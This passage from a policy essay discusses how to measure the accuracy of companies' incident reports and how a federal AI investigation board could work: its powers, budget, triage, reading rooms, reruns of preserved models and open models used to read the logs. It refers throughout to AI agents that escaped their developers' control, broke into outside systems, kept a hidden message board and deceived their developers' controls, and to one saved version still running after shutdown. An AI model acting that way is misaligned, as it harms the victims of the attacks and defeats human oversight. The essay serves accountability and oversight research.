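The number of false accounts exposed does not show how often companies misstate incidents, because exposure requires other evidence and someone to check it. Suppose companies describe 1,000 incidents and misstate 10% of them. If other evidence exists for 20% of the misstated incidents and someone checks half of those, the public learns of ten false accounts. If companies instead misstate 40%, but other evidence exists for only 5% of the misstated incidents, the same rate of checking also exposes ten.

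Looking only at incidents for which other evidence exists would not solve this. Companies may be more careful when they know that a victim has its own logs, which would make their accounts of those incidents more accurate than usual. But investigators tend to look hardest at accounts that already seem suspicious, which would make companies appear less accurate than they are. Both effects are plausible, and nobody knows which is larger.

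The evidence for honesty has the same problem, because outsiders see only the incidents that companies disclose and cannot count the rest. California's complaint against OpenAI is a rare exception. It alleges that the company publicly disclosed only about a third of its known losses of control during testing. That figure does not show whether the published accounts were accurate.

### How to measure accuracy

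A proper study would compare companies' first statements with the full records for a complete set of incidents, chosen before anyone knew which statements were wrong. The set would need a definition that does not depend on harm or publicity, such as the one in federal guidance from October 2026. As Hoefer explains, that definition covers significant actions that an agent takes without instructions and that compromise its operator's controls, whether or not they affect anyone outside the company.

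Researchers would save each company's first statement and divide it into checkable claims, such as when the incident began, how many systems the agent entered and whether anyone had seen a warning. They could also save what the company told regulators, since Cruise gave different audiences different amounts of information. About a year later, they would compare each claim with the logs and staff messages. They should record omissions as well as false claims, because the clip Cruise showed journalists was genuine footage but incomplete.

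Researchers would also need to check the list of incidents, because a list compiled by the company will leave out any incidents the company missed or concealed. For example, the first of Anthropic's two searches found only three of the four break-ins now known. Researchers could read a random sample of raw transcripts and look for incidents missing from the list.

The direction of the errors would also be informative. Honest mistakes made under time pressure should sometimes make a company look worse than it deserves. If researchers found ten errors and nine favoured the company, chance would be an unlikely explanation, because a fair coin gives nine or more heads in ten tosses only about 1% of the time. Such a pattern would not prove lying, since staff may check an unflattering finding more carefully than a flattering one, or stop looking once they have an explanation they like. Anthropic's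 July errors fit that pattern, but there are too few to support a conclusion.

A small study could rule out only very high rates of misstatement. If researchers checked 30 incidents and found no false accounts, the true rate could still be almost 10%. To lower that upper limit to 1%, they would need to check about 300 incidents and find no false accounts. One company may not have that many incidents in a year, so a regulator would have to combine several companies' records.

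Some claims would remain hard to score even with complete access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive non-public data from the company. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. This disagreement is about how to interpret evidence, so researchers should count it separately from errors such as a wrong date or an omitted victim.

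Developers could still keep the logs. A regulator could require them to admit researchers who draw their own samples, much as Illinois will require them to admit auditors from 2028. But developers would have to preserve the logs until the comparison, including those from incidents they had not yet noticed.

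## Could an AI investigation board do the work?

A right to sample a developer's logs is of little use to an agency that cannot interpret them. Sceptics of outside investigation doubt that a public body could understand these records, finish before its findings were out of date, and protect the secrets it learned. Several proposals would still create such a body, with the NTSB as the obvious model.

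### Who wants a board, and with what powers

Arnold and Llerena argued in July for wider reporting duties. In September they went further and called for a new federal body with power to compel documents and testimony and to examine AI systems, according to Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026). MacKenzie's *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident* describes a coalition's smaller request to the administration for a single independent investigation of the July breach, with help from outside auditors.

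A bill from Senator Ed Markey would create a five-member Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations, which would employ engineers, malware analysts and forensic specialists, according to *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026). The president would appoint the members for five-year terms, subject to Senate approval, and no more than three could come from one party. The board would review hacks by AI agents that affect federal systems or critical infrastructure. A literal reading of that scope might exclude the July breach, because Hugging Face is a private company that hosts models and datasets, though Markey clearly has such escapes in mind.

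GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief by Zaheed Kara, starts from the reporting laws in US states and the EU. It has seven recommendations:

1. Make companies report near misses.
2. Cover incidents that models cause during training, testing and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Make it easier to trace an agent to whoever is running it.
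5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Try out safe harbours, which shield companies from some penalties if they report early and candidly.
7. Make developers plan repairs, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

The fourth would have helped Hugging Face, which did not know for days whose agents had attacked it. The fifth would fill the main gap in the state laws. The sixth needs careful drafting, because a safe harbour that also protected the logs from subpoenas would deprive victims of evidence. The safe harbour could instead protect only the report and leave the underlying data open to the courts.

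CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, proposed an investigating agency in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, well before the 2026 breaches. Its scheme combines compulsory reports from companies, voluntary reports from individuals and groups, and reports from the public and journalists, because each type misses something. In healthcare, for example, CSET found that voluntary reporting had left out incidents and produced data that researchers could not compare. An independent board would then look for the root cause of significant incidents.

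| Proposal | What the investigator would cover | Records and staff | The model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arnold and Llerena | Escapes like the one in July | Power to compel documents and testimony | Power to examine it |
| Markey's bill | Agents' hacks of federal systems or critical infrastructure; near misses | Power to subpoena witnesses | – |
| GovAI | Serious incidents and near misses, including internal ones | Developers must keep specified data | – |
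| CSET | Significant AI incidents | Compulsory reports; some automatic data collection | – |

*A dash means that the proposal's summary does not settle the point.*

A board that can question staff but cannot stop the developer from altering or deleting the model may lose its best means of checking what staff say. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan House bill, would help with this. It would require companies to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and preserve forensic records, including model weights and telemetry, according to Rep. Lieu's office (*House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*).

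The Kill Switch Act would also let regulators slow a model down or order a complete shutdown. That would combine learning from incidents with enforcement, and a company that feared a shutdown might describe an incident as mildly as it could. Wei and Heim, whose framework sets out seven choices for designers of reporting systems, advise keeping learning and enforcement apart. Markey's bill separates the board from enforcement and bars it from assigning legal fault.

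The proposals also differ on who would learn the results. Markey complained that the public was getting critical details piecemeal, and CSET wants a board's work to educate the public as well as policymakers. A confidential circular to developers could satisfy GovAI's recommendation to share lessons across the industry. A statute should require the board to publish its factual findings itself, as the NTSB does, so that readers can check its conclusions against them.

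### Lessons from the Cyber Safety Review Board

The United States has already tried a board of this kind for hacking. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which wrote the severe report on Microsoft, began with a 2021 executive order from President Biden. DFRLab's *Future-Proofing the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024) describes its job as investigating complex cybersecurity failures and turning the lessons into recommendations. Its members kept their regular jobs while they served. The board could have up to 20 members from government and industry, and DHS appointed 15 at first, according to PubKGroup's *Biden Administration Establishes Cyber Safety Review Board*.

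Members from industry knew the technology well, but some worked for competitors or customers of the companies under review. The deputy chair, Heather Adkins, worked for Google, which competes with Microsoft. For the Microsoft review, Dmitri Alperovitch, who ran a think tank, acted as deputy chair instead.

Replacing one person is harder in advanced AI than in a field with plenty of experts, because a few companies employ many of the people who could read the logs, and former staff may still own shares. An AI board would do better to hire full-time investigators and require them to sell any shares in those companies before they start. It could still ask industry experts factual questions, as the NTSB does with the parties to its investigations, without giving them a vote.

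The Cyber Safety Review Board had no subpoena power, but Microsoft cooperated, and the board learned enough to show that the company had no evidence for its published explanation of the stolen key. This is good evidence that outsiders can competently investigate a technology company's records. It is weaker evidence that they could investigate a company that refuses to cooperate, and California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI gave incomplete answers even to a subpoena.

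The board also had trouble with its choice of cases. Biden's order told it to start with SolarWinds, a Russian operation that had broken into several federal agencies. It instead reviewed a flaw in the widely used Log4j software, and never produced a report on SolarWinds. Whatever the reason, a SolarWinds review would have had to examine the government's own failures, and federal officials held about half the board's seats. DHS's *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023) would have let the board open a review by a two-thirds vote of its members or at the direction of the president or the secretary, but Congress did not pass it.

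In January 2025, DHS dismissed all the board's members, along with those of its other advisory committees. The board was then examining Salt Typhoon, a Chinese operation against telephone companies, and never finished the review. Four Democratic senators later asked DHS to restore the board, as ExecutiveGov's *Senators Call for Reestablishment of Cyber Attack Investigation Group* reported. A new administration can end a board created by executive order, even in the middle of a case.

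A statute would protect a board better, though not completely. The NTSB started in 1967 inside the Department of Transportation, and Congress separated it in 1974. President Trump still removed board member Alvin Brown in 2025, before Brown's term ended. Herr (2024) told the Senate that the first body to investigate civil air accidents dated from the 1920s, and that the Cyber Safety Review Board was not yet in its final form. Congress should probably expect to revise a first AI board too.

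It is unclear whether Congress will create an AI investigation board. In November 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) described another bill, this time with support from both parties. Two weeks later, according to *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026), House Democrats wanted new rules in response to the agents' hacks, while Republicans complained that the government was not enforcing existing laws.

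### What a budget like the NTSB's would buy

NTSB's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) asks for $145 million to run the agency with the equivalent of 445 full-time staff, plus $42 million to move its headquarters. The agency expects more than 1,300 new domestic cases a year and about 450 foreign ones, fewer than in its older published figures. Dividing the running costs by all 1,750 cases gives about $83,000 each, but the cost per case varies widely because the board leads some inquiries into airliner crashes and only assists with the foreign cases.

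AI companies have many more events to investigate. In *Scoop*, published by Axios on 26 September, Mills (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. If there were 20,000, investigating each at the NTSB's average cost would require about $1.7 billion, more than 11 times the NTSB's budget.

Most of these events won't deserve a board investigation. In ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company was ranking events by severity and effect on outsiders, that some were closer to spam, and that it had found nothing else on the scale of the Hugging Face breach. Many could also be repeats of one fault. But OpenAI decides which events look serious, so a board that accepted its ranking would have the same selection problem as the reviewers who received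 the company's first transcripts.

Hiring would be as difficult as funding the work. The NTSB's staff fell from 445 in fiscal 2024 to 416 in September 2025 because of departures and a federal hiring freeze. The NTSB's plan for its own use of AI lists a shortage of specialised AI talent and the need for computing power among the obstacles. An AI board would need AI specialists and computing power from its first day, and would have to recruit the specialists from companies that can pay far more.

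### Choosing five cases out of 30,000

Suppose a new AI board has 100 staff, of whom 60 are investigators. At the NTSB's cost per employee, about $326,000, it would need roughly $33 million a year. If each investigator works 45 weeks a year, the board has 2,700 weeks of investigators' time. Suppose also that developers report 30,000 episodes in a year, which software sorts into 3,000 sets by apparent cause.

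| Stage | Cases | Work on each | Investigator-weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First look at every set | 3,000 | Two hours | 150 |
| Check of rejected episodes, chosen at random | 300 | Two hours | 15 |
| Desk review | 300 | One person for two weeks | 600 |
| Short inquiry | 30 | Four people for six weeks | 720 |
| Full inquiry | 5 | Eight people for 26 weeks | 1,040 |

These add up to 2,525 weeks, which leaves 175 for emergencies and for checking whether companies have made earlier repairs. All the workloads are invented, and a board might do better or worse. With these numbers, only one episode in 6,000 gets a full inquiry. Doubling the number of investigators would raise full inquiries from five to about 18 if the other stages stayed the same, because the fixed screening work would already be covered.

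The random check takes little effort and lets the board see whether its screening works. But even if the board finds no serious cases among 300 rejects, the true rate could be almost 1%, which would mean almost 270 missed cases among all 27,000. Finding none in the sample therefore wouldn't justify ending the checks.

The board also needs a rule for which incidents get a desk review. Harm alone is a poor test because it would have excluded the hidden message board in May 2026. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the FRONTIER Act's definition of a critical safety incident. Three of its four triggers require no harm: unauthorised access to a model's weights, deception by a model to get around its developer's controls, and loss of control. If OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 losses of control, as California's complaint alleges, OpenAI alone would fill over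 a quarter of the 300 places.

For the full inquiries, a board could favour cases that reveal a new kind of failure or a failure that the developer took weeks to notice. Investigators might learn less from a fifth break-in with a known cause than from a near miss that nobody can explain. The board could also draw one of the five cases at random from the short inquiries, so that companies couldn't predict which incidents investigators would study closely.

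### Management decisions belong in the record

A board could spend its whole budget studying the models and learn little about why people let them run. Nguyen and colleagues object to calling the July agents "rogue", because the word draws attention away from the managers who set the goals and the safeguards. They describe the events as a sequence of decisions over 64 days, starting on 26 May, when an internal team noticed the agents' message board. The sequence includes the decisions to let the tests continue in June and to restart them in July.

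OpenAI confirmed on 20 July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, but did not shut down the research models until 23 July. It stopped training and running them on 25 July, and on 29 July found one saved version still active. Nguyen and colleagues also point out that OpenAI had deliberately loosened its rules for some of this work.

These facts raise questions about who could stop a test, what the consequences of stopping it would have been, and whether the people who restarted the work knew about the May warning. An investigator would find the answers in staff messages, approval records and interviews, not in the agents' transcripts. Most of the AI-related material in the public file on the 2018 Uber crash was also about governance.

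Nguyen and colleagues go further and argue that a model's output is simply the result of human processes and decisions. That is a sound starting point for assigning responsibility, but engineers also need to know which decision to change. The outside reviewers needed the agents' reasoning to work out the likely motive for the July attack, and the right repair depends on that motive. A board therefore needs records of both the human decisions and the agents' reasoning, and engineers and managers should each give their account of the same events.

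Staff may say little if their words could get them fired or be used in a lawsuit. They can speak more openly to a board that does not assign fault, but its report can still state that an engineer received an alert at a certain time and let the test continue. Courts and regulators can then decide whether anyone broke the law, using evidence they gather themselves.

### Secrets and unpatched flaws

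Every investigator who reads the logs could leak them. Governments also have trouble protecting their files. In October 2026, a hacktivist group claimed to have obtained personnel records from DHS, which would receive reports under the Kill Switch Act. Stolen AI transcripts could include methods for breaking into many companies.

A reading room would reduce this risk. The board's staff would work on the developer's premises, on computers without an internet connection, and leave with notes instead of raw files. Before they left, a security specialist would check the notes for passwords, working attacks and customers' details. The specialist should work for the board, because a developer that reviewed the notes could learn what investigators suspected or remove embarrassing passages by calling them "sensitive".

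The developer would still control the building and the computers, but the investigators could bring their own search software and check the files against hashes the developer had deposited elsewhere. For internal tests with little customer data, the board could take an encrypted copy to a secure government site, so the developer could not watch the whole investigation.

Public reports can mention a flaw without teaching people to use it. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reported that the agents had escaped through a flaw in outside software, and that OpenAI had disclosed the flaw and was helping with a patch but had not publicly named the maker or the bug. A board could also withhold these details, then publish them once users had installed the patch. It should set a date for reconsidering the secrecy, because otherwise a company might leave the flaw unpatched and the report incomplete.

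### Inquiries that outlast the model

By the time a board explains a model's behaviour, the developer may have replaced that model. The Cyber Safety Review Board announced its Microsoft review in August 2023 and published the report almost eight months later, in April 2024. That was faster than the NTSB's 18 months for Jackson Hole, but AI developers can release several new models in eight months.

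Early factual reports would answer much of this objection. Under the international aviation rules, which allow 30 days for a preliminary report, an AI board's first account of the July breach would have been due on 19 August 2026, a week before OpenAI published its own. The report could give the sequence of events, the systems affected and any urgent repairs, and leave the motives for later. Explanations of management failures also stay useful longer than explanations of a particular model, because the same people and procedures may govern the next one.

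A board can't begin until it learns about an incident. In June 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into a statistics portal used by Services Australia, the country's social services agency. Johnson reports that OpenAI discovered the break-in in August, and that Australia's prime minister said the company did not tell him until 10 September, when it wrote to a general government inbox. Governments could get such reports read sooner by publishing an address that staff monitor day and night. In the United States, according to Hoefer, the White House task force has put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for developers to report incidents.

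### Testing the preserved model

Logs show what a model did in one run, but sometimes an investigator needs to know what it would have done if one detail had been different. Anthropic revised its explanation of its own break-ins after rerunning the model with details changed. The outside reviewers of the July breach could not do such reruns.

Supervised access would let a board test the model without taking possession of it. The developer would hold the weights, surrounding software and settings in a locked state. The board's investigators would write the test and watch the developer's engineers run it in an isolated environment. The board and the developer would each keep the results, so neither could discard an unfavorable run without the other knowing.

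A handful of runs would not be enough, because models can respond differently to the same input. Suppose an agent attacks a real system in 5% of runs. Investigators who ran the test 20 times would have about a 36% chance (0.95^20) of seeing no attack, and they would need 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The tests also have to reproduce the original conditions, which may be impossible if hundreds of agents took part and the messages they exchanged have been lost.

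### Whose AI reads the logs?

Investigators who depend on a developer's model to read its logs may miss whatever that model misses. The July reviewers took that risk when they had an OpenAI model do most of the reading.

Using a rival's model would avoid that dependence, but the rival might benefit from an unflattering report, and if the model ran on the rival's servers, the board would have to send the developer's secrets there. A model with public weights, running on the board's own computers, avoids both problems. Hugging Face investigated its own intrusion this way after other models had refused to help, and Public Citizen's *AI Cybersecurity Incidents Show Self-Regulation Can’t Work* notes that the episode became part of the debate over such models.

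An open model can also make mistakes, and it may have learned some of the same tendencies as the model under investigation. The board should test the open model before relying on it. Suppose investigators hide 50 invented transcripts containing deception among the real ones, and the open model finds 40. If people then confirm 24 real cases among the other transcripts it flagged, the true number is probably nearer 30, because the model appears to miss a fifth of them. The invented cases need to be as subtle as the real ones, or the test will overstate the model's accuracy. Running a second, unrelated model on the same files would help find cases the first one missed.

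The computing would cost little compared with staff. The July reviewers estimated that their use of OpenAI's models cost $400,000. At that rate, five full inquiries would need $2 million of computing, or about 6% of the hypothetical board's budget. Investigators who know when to doubt a summary and check the transcript would be harder to find than the money for computing.
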